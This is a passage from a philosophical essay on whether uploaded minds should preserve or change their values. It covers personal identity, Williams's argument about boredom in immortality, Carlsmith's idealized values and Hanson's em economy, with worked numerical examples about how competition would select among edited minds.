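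Even without a veto, free reflection might not preserve much of the person. Armstrong suggests asking how many different final outcomes the process allows. If ten trillion sets of starting values led to only a thousand outcomes, he thinks the process would clearly be flawed, presumably because the result would depend more on the process than on the person. Another reader replies that there may be far fewer satisfactory end points than starting points. Finnveden and colleagues similarly allow that, if there are moral truths to discover, all institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously might end up behaving alike, and only those that refused some inquiries would stay different.

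Keeping our emotions the same might not keep the rest of our lives the same. The reader who proposed the timer also argues that emotions are part of a larger system, so we protect little by leaving them alone while we expand our intellects and transform our surroundings. For example, Ruth's fear of losing people might serve her well while her friends are mortal, but badly once they keep backups. Yudkowsky accepts that we can't keep exactly the emotions we have now forever, and he doubts that anyone wants to crave chocolate-chip cookies until the last star dies, though a reader replied in 2024 that they did.

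### What a past self may demand

In *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky warns, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." He also asks why a past self's wish to change back should bind the present one. Parfit's nobleman tried to bind his later self by getting a promise from his wife. An upload could bind her later self more thoroughly by giving a trusted operator the sole ability to change her motives.

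Gandhi seems entitled to stop himself at five pills, but some of the reasons don't apply to most edits. His later selves would kill people, and the victims have a claim against him whatever he promised. After five pills, at 95%, he also has $5 million to give away because his original self made a bargain with a limit, and he remembers agreeing to it. Suppose instead that Ruth drifts over two centuries from loving company to loving solitude. She harms nobody and breaks no agreement. The earlier Ruth could object only that she would have disliked the result, and the present Ruth could object to going back for the same reason.

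Uploads also have less need to bind their later selves than humans do. If Ruth wants someone with her present values to exist in two hundred years, she can arrange for the company to restart today's saved state then, without interfering with the solitary Ruth. This would require some extra hardware, and the two women might both want the same house or claim the same sister. Her case for binding her later self is strongest for things the two can't share, such as a promise to care for someone or money set aside for a cause.

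A binding commitment becomes a form of value lock-in if it can't be undone. Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the future locked in if it was once uncertain but the range of likely outcomes has since become much smaller. They argue that a dominant institution with advanced AI could keep its values for at least millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could never revise. They add that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. Ruth could lock her values in this sense, so that she could still change them but accidents and side effects could not. That would protect her from drift, but not from a seller like Gandhi's, because Gandhi decides to take each pill.

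She could close this gap by requiring her earlier selves to agree. If the company saved one Ruth a year and gave each a vote, she would have to persuade Ruths from different decades to approve a change, so a passing mood would not be enough. But the earliest Ruths would gradually lose their influence, since after a century the most recent fifty-one would outnumber all the rest, and a Ruth who wanted an edit could save extra states to vote for it. She could prevent this by giving the earliest Ruth a permanent veto, but then she could never make a change that the woman who came out of the scanner could not accept.

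## Whether staying the same is worth wanting

If a permanent veto for the earliest Ruth worked as intended, then eight hundred years after the scan Ruth would still love her sister, miss her friend and laugh at the same jokes. Anyone who recommends such safeguards assumes that this would be a success, but some philosophers think it would be a misfortune. The best-known argument for their view comes from Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973).

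### Three hundred years at thirty-seven

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek. In it, Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir at thirty-seven and lives for another three hundred years without ageing. By then she finds her life so empty that she refuses the next dose and dies. Williams thought she was right to refuse. He held that an endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is me and the life fits the aims that make me want to go on living now.

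He called those aims categorical desires. Most people want oxygen only because they need it to stay alive, so that desire gives them no reason to go on living. A wish to finish a novel or to see their children grow up does give them a reason. Ruth's wish to keep her sister company in old age is a categorical desire.

Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the argument in several steps, which come down to four:

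1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she has now.
2. She will then either become intolerably bored or develop new categorical desires.
3. If she is bored, she has no reason to continue. If her desires are all new, she has no reason now to want the life that they would fill.
4. So she has no reason now to want to live beyond that point.

The argument is a problem for Ruth whether or not she preserves herself, because she will get bored if her character stays fixed and can't look forward to her future if it changes. It could also apply to her soon, because one of Hanson's kilo-ems would live through Elina's three hundred years in less than four calendar months.

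Few people seem to agree with Williams. Pereira and Timmerman think that most people believe the best life they could have would be endless, though people's answers depend on how they are asked. In a survey cited in Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% later said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress.

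### Whether boredom is bound to come

Some projects have no end. John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin imagine someone who wants to read every novel in the world while others keep writing new ones. Neil Levy suggests the pursuit of truth and justice as examples. J. J. Wisnewski imagines a musician who masters every instrument and then starts inventing more.

Shelly Kagan, whom Pereira and Timmerman quote, answers that a project can lose its appeal even if it is never finished. After a billion great paintings, the next one may be different without being new in any way that matters to the viewer. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find this absurd when applied to love and friendship. They think nobody reaches a point where they have so many close friends that another would add nothing to their life.

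Fischer also distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from those that people can repeat. Someone who has climbed Everest may not want to climb it again, but a favourite song stays enjoyable if it isn't played too often. Suppose a song is worth 10 when it is fresh, each hearing halves its worth, and half of whatever is missing returns every month. If Ruth plays it daily, she soon gets only about 0.4 from each hearing. If she plays it monthly, she gets 6.7, and if she plays it yearly, she gets almost 10, for as long as she lives. But if each hearing also permanently removes 1% of the song's appeal, even yearly hearings will eventually wear it out, much as a long series of small edits would wear away Ruth's links to her present self. Fischer needs the recovery to be complete, or nearly so, and human lives are too short to show whether it is.

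Forgetting might keep an immortal from getting bored. Christopher Belshaw points out that his boredom at seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time depends on remembering the other nineteen. An immortal with an ordinary memory could reread the same novels for ever and enjoy them. Roy Perrett finds the prospect "nauseating", because a person who keeps losing track of her progress can't get anywhere. Uploads could forget much faster and more completely than Belshaw's reader. Ruth could delete her memory of a play on the way home from the theatre, or restart from a state saved before she had seen it. Shulman's short-lived copies would never run long enough to get bored, but no single copy of Ruth would have a long life.

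Ruth could also ask the company to remove her capacity for boredom. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about life after technology has solved most practical problems, Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom, which such technology could abolish, from whether a life is interesting. Williams, who had anticipated the difficulty, thought of boredom as something close to perception, a way of noticing that one's relation to the world has become poor. If he was right, she might never notice that anything was missing from her life once she could no longer be bored.

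Boredom may not matter as much as Williams supposed. Thaddeus Metz imagines that Mother Teresa found every moment of her work with the sick boring. Her life would still have had meaning, and she would still have had a reason to go on. The same would be true of an upload who spent five hundred dull years maintaining a hospital's records. Metz's example supports a long life of service better than a long life spent for oneself, but it shows that a mind can have reasons to continue even when it no longer enjoys its life.

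### Whether a changed life is worth hoping for

If Ruth avoids boredom by developing new desires, Williams thinks her later life will be no use to her present self. Pereira and Timmerman think it more plausible that he meant this figuratively than that she would literally become somebody else. On the figurative reading, she would survive, but in a life whose point she cannot see now. McMahan's young patient, who can live sixty more years only by losing his memories and his character, faces the same loss within days.

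Sophie-Grace Chappell replies that people with long lives don't usually change all at once. Their projects overlap like the threads of a rope, which stays unbroken even though no single thread runs its whole length. Someone of thirty therefore has reason to care about the person she will be at a thousand. Marya Schechtman answers that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. Pereira and Timmerman add that gradual change may be more disturbing than sudden change, and ask the reader to imagine slowly becoming a political extremist or growing obsessed with golf.

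Like Parfit's chain of strong connections, the rope explains how Ruth could survive to the age of a thousand, but not why she should be pleased about what she will be doing then.

David Benatar's objection to Williams does more to answer that. Small children have almost none of the desires they will have as adults. Pereira and Timmerman report that one of them, as a child, wanted to be a professional footballer, had no idea what a philosopher was, and would have found his actual future very strange. It would be absurd to conclude that he had no reason to grow up. So a person can have reason to want a future in which she has aims she doesn't have now.

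A defender of Williams could say that a child has less to lose. A boy's football career is only a daydream, but Ruth has spent decades building her friendships and would be giving up something real. This distinction seems fair, but it makes the loss one consideration to weigh against others, whereas Williams needed the loss to remove every reason for going on. A long life could still be worth having if it contained enough good, even by standards Ruth would only learn later.

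Others draw more modest conclusions. A. G. Gorman accepts that people with certain special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but argues that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), which examines Chappell's dispute with Williams, finds that neither side has firm grounds for its claims and suggests that the debate may not make sense as it stands.

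Gorman's bet is less daunting for an upload. Elina could stop only by dying, but Ruth could pause herself, or have an earlier state restarted if she grew bored. She could also run a copy a thousand times faster than herself and ask it after four months what its first three centuries had been like. But the copy would have to live through those centuries, so Ruth would still be making the bet, on someone else's behalf.

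### Values that may be mistaken

An unchanging character can also harm other people. An uploaded racist whose original self had to approve every later version would stay racist for as long as he ran, and by his own standards the safeguard would have worked. People alive now are probably wrong about something comparably serious without knowing what it is, and an upload who locks in her values today will lock in that mistake too.

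Reflection can destroy good values as well as bad ones, so Ruth shouldn't necessarily let hers change freely. Suppose she has twenty moral convictions, three of them mistaken, and that a century of reflection would have a 50% chance of correcting each mistake and a 10% chance of overturning each sound conviction. On average she would correct 1.5 mistakes and make 1.7 new ones. If the chance of overturning a sound conviction were 5%, she would make only 0.85 new mistakes and end up with fewer than she started with. The better her values are to begin with, the more reliable her reflection has to be to improve them. If she stays open to change, though, she can revisit her errors in the following century, an advantage this calculation leaves out.

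All this assumes that a conviction can be sound or mistaken. That is easy to understand if there are moral facts. People who doubt that moral facts exist often say that what is valuable for a person depends on what she would value under better conditions, for example if she knew all the facts and had thought about them carefully. On that view, Ruth could be wrong about her values in roughly the way someone can be wrong about what she would enjoy.

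In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) says he was attracted to this view for years but came to doubt that it could provide a single authoritative answer. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, reflected between tiny machines, that carry out a computation. He can't explain the computation to anyone smaller, but he says it is a little like happiness. The present Carlsmith would rather create a field of contented puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that any fact settles whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that his present self can't, or has become alien to him.

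More information would not settle it either. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel has to decide whether the process that reveals his true values includes reading it. If he read it, he would then say yes. The order of events could matter too, since someone who encounters the Stoics before libertarians may end up with different values than if she had encountered them in the reverse order.

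Ruth might try to choose the process by her present attitudes to reflection, but she may be as undecided about those as about everything else, and they could be mistaken. If she uses the attitudes she would have after reflecting, her reasoning is circular. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by whatever vote the best voting system would produce. The approval of whoever comes out of a process isn't enough to justify it either, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could sincerely approve of the change.

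An upload could carry out some of Carlsmith's thought experiments. Ruth could make ten copies of herself, give each the same library in a different order, and ask them after a thousand years what she ought to value. If nine independently concluded that she had neglected animal suffering, she would have reason to take this seriously, although a single persuasive book might have converted all nine. If they returned with ten incompatible philosophies, she would have learned that her present character doesn't determine where reflection leads. Carlsmith tolerates a good deal of such disagreement. His possible wiser selves might differ about almost everything and still agree on some points, such as that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks.

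If Ruth has no firm convictions, she has nothing to lose by reflecting, because either the copies converge on the right answer or no answer is better than any other. But if she is certain that she would never abandon her sister, and no fact makes the copies' opinions better than hers, she could lose something she cares about and gain nothing.

Carlsmith concludes that a person can't spend her life trying to approximate an ideal version of herself, and that at some point she has to make choices that settle who she is. This weakens the case for letting values develop in the hope of finding the true ones, and equally the case for preserving them exactly as they are. If Ruth's loyalties and ambitions are still partly unsettled, her present values don't yet form a finished standard. A program that froze her on the day of the scan would settle the conflicts among them in favour of whichever desire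 was strongest at the time.

### Growing up a second time

Bostrom's 2008 essay makes the case for large changes. He defines a posthuman as a being whose capacity for at least one of three things (staying healthy and active, thinking, or feeling) is far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be very good for them.

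As part of his argument, Bostrom compares human experience to a narrow valley where a tribe has always lived. A sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, forests and a sea that stretch to the horizon. Nobody has explored them, but it would be odd to assume that everything worth having is in the valley. Minds with greater capacities could likewise have far more kinds of experience than human minds can, and Bostrom thinks it would show a lack of imagination to suppose that humans already have the best ones. His argument doesn't show that any particular change would be good, and the wider range of experiences presumably includes more misery as well.

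Even if the sea is beautiful, it may not suit the villagers. Bostrom illustrates this with Joe Bloggs, who agrees that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. It doesn't follow that Bloggs would benefit from turning into Haydn, since he would have to lose all his own memories, goals and skills on the way. Becoming posthuman need not be like that. Bostrom thinks the case for saying that someone survives a radical enhancement is strongest if:

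- it adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- it happens gradually;
- the person chooses each step freely and competently;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

He doesn't require all seven. Ruth's edit to her grief would meet most of them, though it would happen all at once and take something away. Joining the group of forty would endanger her old relationships and probably some of her basic desires.

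Nicholas Agar disagrees with Bostrom about whether the person who changes would benefit. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement but argues that radical enhancement would cut people off from experiences and relationships they value as human beings. He compares the change to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people who have been replaced assure the others that they will be happier. A human who has not yet been replaced has no reason to be reassured by this, and Ruth was right to discount her edited copy's advice for the same reason.

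Bostrom defends radical change mainly by comparing it to growing up. Adults have vastly greater mental capacities than infants and remember almost nothing of infancy. He argues that if identity is defined loosely enough to survive growing up, it can survive a further change of similar size. If it is defined so strictly that growing up destroys it, losing it is not a misfortune, because nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up. He also asks critics not to judge technological change more strictly than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

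The argument works well against the claim that all radical change is a kind of death. It is less effective against Agar, who can grant that Ruth would survive. Infants have no marriages or unfinished books to lose, and they grow up among people who have already gone through the same change. Bostrom accepts that commitments can count against a change. In his example, Mr Bloggs is so devoted to his wife, who doesn't want him to become posthuman, that becoming posthuman might be bad for him. Bostrom treats this as a special case, but a milder version would apply to anyone whose happiness depends on people who intend to stay as they are. The disagreement might therefore depend on what everyone else does. If Ruth's sister and friends enhanced themselves at the same pace, Ruth could keep most of what Agar thinks she would lose.

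### People who do not mind losing themselves

So far we have assumed that the person considering a change wants to go on being herself, or at least minds if she doesn't. Some people say they mind very little. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit writes that he once felt that his life was a glass tunnel, through which he moved faster every year towards darkness at the end. When he came to believe that identity consists only in physical and psychological connections, the walls of the tunnel disappeared. He cared less about the rest of his own life and about his death, and more about other people.

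Many Buddhists also deny that there is a lasting self, and traditionally hold that understanding this reduces suffering. To test whether it reduces the fear of death, Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners in *Death and the Self* (2018). The monastics denied the continuity of the self more firmly than any other group. They also feared death the most, and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. A person's doctrine about the self apparently isn't a reliable guide to how they feel about death, though long meditative practice might still make some people less protective of themselves.

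A blogger's account in *Ontological Qualia* offers similar evidence. It uses the philosopher Daniel Kolak's names for three views. Closed individualism is the ordinary belief that each person is a single subject who lasts over time. Empty individualism holds that a subject exists only for an instant, and open individualism holds that there is only one subject, who has everyone's experiences. At sixteen, the blogger had a mystical experience of being a universal mind, became an open individualist, and more or less lost a fear of death that had caused long periods of misery in childhood. Years later, the blogger was for a time completely convinced of empty individualism. This was one of the worst experiences of the blogger's life, because every suffering moment then seemed to be trapped in its suffering for ever. Parfit, whom the blogger counts as an empty individualist, had found a closely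 related belief consoling.

The blogger suspects that such beliefs may feel good or bad only because of how human brains work. An upload could then edit the feeling, or choose whichever belief was most comforting. Comfort is no evidence that a belief is true, but it would affect what people were willing to become. If Ruth sincerely believed that she was the subject of every life, she would not fear ceasing to exist when an edit turned her into someone else. She could still object that the new woman would neglect her sister. People who are indifferent to identity keep their other values, and an open individualist like Ruth might guard those values fiercely because she believes she will be the one who suffers if they fail.

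Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) describes an upload, Peer, who seems to have given up values as well. He lives in a private world where software replaces one all-consuming passion with another at random intervals. At one point he has made more than 160,000 table legs on a lathe and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he was devoted to mathematics, and before that he composed hundreds of comic operas.

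Peer is never bored, so he avoids Williams's first danger. Whether he avoids the second depends on what he wants. The woodworker has no interest in the opera composer's ambitions, and by their standard his life is a waste. But Peer also wants to live as a series of enthusiasts, and a future full of passions he can't predict serves that aim very well. The more serious complaint is that his satisfaction doesn't depend on whether what he is doing is worthwhile. He would be just as happy making the legs if they fell apart in his hands, as long as the software kept him happy. Someone who cares only about how life feels won't see this as a loss, and Peer has no reason to accept anyone else's judgment.

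Even Peer has barred the software from altering a few things, including his attachment to Kate, another upload. He also keeps the software itself. If he didn't, and each new passion had a 1% chance of making him want to switch it off, his chance of still living this way after a hundred changes would be only about 37%. To go on changing who he is indefinitely, he would have to protect his wish to do so from those changes.

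## Which minds would come to exist

Peer passes through a very wide range of minds because he hardly cares which one he has next. Most uploads would be choosier, so the range would be narrower. How much narrower would depend on what they wanted to keep and which of them made the most copies.

### Ten minds on a line

In a simple model, the possible minds are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. Ruth starts at 0, and one edit can move her by at most 1. A brain partway between two designs may not function, as Yudkowsky warned in *Changing Emotions*, so the model has no working mind at 6, leaving ten working minds.

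| What Ruth requires | Minds she can reach | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity with the mind just before | 0 to 5 | 60% |
| A distance of at most 3 from where she started | 0 to 3 | 40% |
| Her present values, which only 0, 1, 2 and 4 share | 0 to 2 | 30% |

The mind at 4 has Ruth's values, but she can't become it without first becoming the mind at 3, which lacks them. Perhaps the mind at 3 is clever enough to see through her friends but not yet wise enough to forgive them. Ruth could promise herself to go straight on to 4, but the mind at 3 would decide whether to keep the promise.

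With better engineering, one edit might move her by 2. She could then step over 3 and reach 4 with her values intact. Someone who required only continuity could step over 6 as well and reach all ten minds, if such a large step still counted as continuous. But an upload who limited her total distance to 3 would stop at 3 whatever the technology.

Cautious people could together still cover much of the line if they started far apart. Suppose another upload, Omar, starts at 8 and also refuses to go further than 3 from there. He can reach 7, 8, 9 and 10, so he and Ruth cover eight of the ten minds. Real humans probably start much closer together, relative to the full range of possible minds.

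Minds also vary in more than one way. If Ruth had 100 independent traits, each on a line like this one, and let every trait move by up to 3, she could reach 4^100 minds, or about 10^60. That is a tiny fraction of the whole space, but far more minds than anyone could ever run. If 3 was instead her limit for all the traits added together, she could reach only 176,851. So uploads who were reluctant to change any one trait very much would hardly reduce the variety of minds that could exist in practice, unless they also limited their total change, which would reduce it enormously.

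### Minds that Ruth would make but not become

These rules limit what Ruth would become, but not which minds she would create. Parents have children whose values differ from theirs, and nobody thinks they have betrayed themselves. Ruth might refuse to become a tireless mathematician with no interest in people and still pay the company to build one. If the company could design that mind directly, it also wouldn't have to pass through the gap at 6.

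An upload who cared only about her own survival would have no reason to object to a new mind that left her alone. But Ruth wants her friends to flourish, so she should not create someone who would harm them, just as she should not become such a person herself. Creating an enemy is worse in one way, because she would have to share the world with it. Her choice of which minds to create should depend on how they would behave, and even a very strange mind may behave well. The mathematician, for example, would not harm her friends, however little he resembled her.

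People might also create minds by accident. Shulman thinks that when researchers try out edits on large numbers of copies, most of the altered copies would be cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Nobody would have agreed to become these copies, yet they might briefly outnumber the healthy ones in the laboratory. An upload who runs such experiments on her own copies must be able to bear doing it, so the work would tend to fall to people with few scruples about what they create.

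### One upload in a thousand

Even if nearly everyone refuses an edit, the few who accept it may come to outnumber the rest. If one upload in 1,000 accepts an edit that makes her line of copies grow 10% faster in every round of copying, the ratio of edited to unedited uploads after *n* rounds is 1.1ⁿ/999. Edited uploads become the majority after 73 rounds, and after 146 rounds only about one upload in 1,100 is unedited.

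| Uploads who accept | Growth advantage per round | Rounds until they are the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 73 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 145 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 695 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 18 |

Making acceptance a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. Only a unanimous refusal would stop the edit for good, and a nearly unanimous one would delay it for a limited time. Surveys of what most people would accept are therefore a poor guide to what most uploads would eventually be like.

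The example assumes that the edit passes intact to every copy, which is easy for software, that the advantage lasts, and that there is enough time. Hanson forecasts that an economy of uploads would double every few weeks, but that the era would last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it. If a round took three weeks, an edit with a 10% advantage would need more than four years to take over, while one with a 50% advantage would need about a year.

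Unedited uploads can grow in number even as their share of the population falls, as long as there is room for everyone to multiply. They begin to disappear only when hardware runs short and the faster-growing line outbids them for it.

### A thousand names

Hanson thinks hardware would run short almost at once. If an employer can copy a good accountant freely, another copy is worth making whenever it would earn more than it costs to run, and each new copy pushes wages down. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks exist. Uploads on such wages needn't suffer hunger, pain or sickness, but they couldn't cover their running costs if they were much less productive than their rivals.

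Employers would therefore copy only the best. All the copies of one original human form a clan, and in this scenario most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known to everyone by a single name. Their members are about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Based on who is productive now, Hanson expects them to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, mindful, religious, usually married, and awake early. Ruth loses whole afternoons to grief, so she would probably not be one of them.

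Most of this selection takes place among existing humans, before anyone edits anything. It would produce an enormous number of minds in very few regions of the space. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* stresses how conformist the result might be, since most of an em's companions would be slightly different copies of itself or members of clans it had long worked with. Because common clans would know one another so well, they would also discriminate against rare ones.

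Hanson thinks uploads could differ from their originals only to a limited extent. Brains adapt to the circumstances they have known and grow inflexible, so after a few subjective centuries an em can't compete with younger copies and has to retire. The limited tweaks he allows would do little to change this. In *Variations*, a chapter on how the em era would change over time, he expects an early burst of discoveries, after which the number of feasible tweaks would grow slowly and perhaps add little value. The new tweaks, together with chance and better knowledge of who is good at what, would gradually concentrate more of the work in the top few clans.

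The tweaks that Hanson discusses mostly reduce an inclination without removing the capacity for it. His main example is sex, which ems don't need for reproduction. They might suppress the desire for it, perhaps with a switch that each em controls, although he thinks the demand for sex and romance would probably persist. An em who switched off her desire for a few days could still fall in love afterwards, so she would have made only a small, reversible move along the line of minds.

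### Cogs, monks or good colleagues

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), a mostly admiring essay on *The Age of Em*, argues that competition would push uploads beyond such mild changes. Stimulants help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and harm to the body. An upload has no body to harm, and its employer could restore it from a backup if the dose drove it mad. Employers could also control the reward centres of their workers' brains, which Alexander considers worse than slavery. If 99% of uploads were horrified by this, an employer would copy the 1% who weren't. He expects workers to become "effectively inhuman", thinking only about the task in front of them.

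In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says this undervalues how human minds work. Behaviours that helped our ancestors compete may still be useful, so employers would do better to repair and adapt them than to discard them. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build relationships, and love can help people build them. He makes no promises about the long term, but he doesn't believe thoughtless workers would be the most productive early on.

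Work breaks are a good test case for this disagreement. According to a passage that Alexander quotes from the book, mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so people need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day. A tweak that removed this need, and did nothing else, would add about 11% to the hours worked, enough to take over in fewer than 73 rounds. Hanson answers that breaks are a deeply entrenched part of being productive and do more than restore motivation. If so, the tweak would have other effects, which might cancel the gain. The dispute is about how many of a mind's apparently wasteful features can be removed with a net gain in productivity, and nobody has been able to test this.

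Removing even a small feature could matter. A reader of Hanson's reply points out that a company would switch to an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power. If these ems paid 5% of their wages to the researchers behind the saving, the researchers would collect 5% of a whole industry's wages until somebody found a better em. That income would attract more researchers, so the supply of tweaks might grow faster than Hanson expects. A review of Hanson's book on the blog Bayesian Investor also lists the difficulty of understanding human-level intelligence among his most uncertain assumptions.

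Slow progress in brain emulation since then supports the view that brains are hard to understand. Hanson also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when the first uploads arrived, which now looks less likely. By September 2026, AI programs were already doing a good deal of skilled work, while brain mapping had only reached the fruit fly. If such programs reach human level first, employers may never need uploads, and we could infer little from competition for jobs about which uploads would exist.

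In *How Human Are Meditators?*, Hanson considers removing the default mode network, the brain regions most active when people daydream, remember the past or think about themselves and others. He suggests that ems could do without much of it if they could work with less ability, rather than less inclination, to manage how others saw them. He adds that experienced meditators try to quieten the same network, and that many people regard their calm as one of the highest human achievements. He argues that such ems can't be both spiritual models and empty shells.

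A reader replied that they could be, because quietening the network for a few moments a day is very different from nearly switching it off. I think this is right, and the difference is more serious because the network is also involved in moral reasoning and in understanding what other people feel. An em whose network no longer worked might not think to check on a neighbour, whereas a meditator can still do so after her session.

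Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib, doubts that employers would need to edit anyone much. He thinks they would choose robot-like humans to scan, so he finds it silly to discuss the love lives of ems. Selection would produce the same narrow range of minds with less editing, since some people already care about little besides their work.

Whether the workers would enjoy themselves is a separate question. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom 2014) warns readers not to answer it by imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. A mind that had lost those attachments wouldn't miss them. But productive minds needn't be contented. One of Hanson's readers fears that the hardest worker might be whoever most dreads deletion, in which case employers would make a million copies of a worker who lives with that dread.

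### Groups that keep their values, until they gamble them

Shulman's superorganisms, groups whose members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims, seem well placed to resist all this, since they replace each copy before its values can drift. Shulman also thinks that always using fresh copies of a rested worker might multiply their output severalfold on short tasks, which would be an overwhelming advantage in a market where a 10% advantage decides who survives. Uploads who refused to be deleted could no longer afford their hardware.

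Stable values are also worth money. A company that develops a better uploaded accountant has to stop others from copying her without a licence, and an accountant who wants more copies of herself has a motive to help the pirates. Members of a superorganism can agree not to multiply beyond the most profitable number and trust one another to keep to it. On this account, competition favours preserving values, at least those that serve the group.

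But competition also rewards edits whose effects nobody fully understands. Shulman writes that competitive pressure could force nearly everyone to adopt an alteration that makes workers more productive but risks insanity or changed values. Suppose each edit in a series makes a line grow 10% faster but has a 20% chance of changing its values without anyone noticing. Only about 11% of the lines that took ten such edits would still have their original values. A line that refused them all would certainly have kept its values, but the others would be growing about 2.6 times as fast.

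This changes what a mind should do to protect its values. Ruth was willing to improve her working memory only if the risk of coming to neglect her friends was below about 9%, because refusing still left her a future worth 6. Now suppose that without the edit she will soon be unable to pay for her hardware, and her friends will lose most of her help. If refusing is worth only 2, the same calculation implies that she should accept any risk below about 82%. She cares about her friends as much as before, but competition has made refusing a much worse option, and it could do the same for a superorganism.

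Shulman also describes how willingness to sacrifice copies could matter in war. In his scenario, two powers could each destroy the other, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but it may be little worse for a superorganism than the daily deletion of its workers, since it can use what it has conquered to rebuild their hardware. Minds that accept such losses might spread because others can't deter them, even if they work no better than anyone else.

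### Losing what people value

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes where such pressures might lead. Bostrom argues that evolution does not tend towards better forms of life. It produced minds that love music and tell jokes only because those minds, or the traits that came with them, reproduced successfully in the circumstances of the time. In an economy of uploads, something else might reproduce better. Shulman summarises the danger as a future in which competition has largely removed happiness, humour and conscious experience.

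In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people hand over one mental task after another to outside programs that do it more cheaply. If those programs aren't conscious and the process never stops, the economy may end up with intelligent organisations in which nobody feels anything, even though nobody intended this. According to *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), a post on Kaj Sotala's blog, human nature can survive only if several things prove impossible, including this kind of outsourcing. The post compares the process to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral genetic material that lost most of their genes in a test tube because shorter strands copied themselves faster.

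In the example of the edit, the mind that takes over is at least Ruth's successor, and a reader could regret only that it differs from her. Bostrom's outsourcers may leave no successor who cares about anything. Each step toward that outcome could still be reasonable, since shopkeepers who rely on calculators, for example, are rarely harmed by losing the ability to do long division.

His essay shows only that competition could have this result. Whether it would depends on whether unconscious programs can do everything a conscious mind does, and on whether they cost less. Humour, for instance, might be a by-product of the way flexible minds notice that two ideas don't fit, in which case it would be hard to remove without making them less intelligent. Hanson's defence of daydreaming is an argument of this kind. But he expects useful features to survive because they are useful, so his argument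 gives no reason to expect the survival of features that people love but that have no economic use.

### Explorers for hire

Andrés Gómez Emilsson's *Wireheading Done Right* (2016) is more hopeful. He calls the enemy a pure replicator, an intelligence "indifferent towards the valence of its conscious states and those of others", where valence means how good or bad an experience feels. A pure replicator puts everything it has into surviving and multiplying, even if it suffers continuously, and so saves the resources that other minds use to make life worth living. He thinks the most dangerous ones may look human, because they would start as ordinary people who gave up everything else to compete.

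His solution is to make good experiences profitable. He imagines collectives of researchers who enter unfamiliar states of consciousness, find out which are valuable, and sell instructions for producing them. The researchers could enter and leave any known state, would keep an accurate picture of the world, and would never feel worse than neutral. Each kind of pleasure would make a different kind easier to reach, so someone would move from energy in the morning to inspiration in the afternoon and deep relaxation at night without getting stuck. The collectives would admit only benevolent people, ideally those who believe that everyone is the same subject of experience.

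If this worked, uploads could remain much the same people while having many experiences that humans can't. An uploaded researcher might spend a day in a mental state that nobody had ever been in, then return to her usual state with her values unchanged. Temporary changes like this would widen the range of experiences far more than the range of lasting characters.

Gómez Emilsson says that the plan needs customers, and a society of pure replicators would have no use for it. He is encouraged by today's market for happiness, which he puts at a trillion dollars, and by how much time people still spend on films, sport and music. Whether uploads would do the same depends on what they have left after paying for their hardware.

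If a million uploads each earned 10% more than they cost to run and spent the surplus on new experiences, they could pay for the hardware of 100,000 explorers. If an upload instead spent her surplus on copying herself, she and her copies would increase by 10% a round, while the number of customers stayed the same. If one in 1,000 did so, the copiers would outnumber the customers after 73 rounds. In a market for pleasure among competing uploads, people who buy nothing would gradually replace the customers.

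It could last if some customers were rich enough not to compete, or if the experiences made their buyers more productive, as a holiday can. In the second case, even a pure replicator would want them, but customers would choose among states by how much work they got done afterwards, which is the kind of selection Gómez Emilsson fears. He knows of no drug that increases both clear thinking and the profound kind of euphoria he values most, and he suspects that the economy will pay only for clear thinking.

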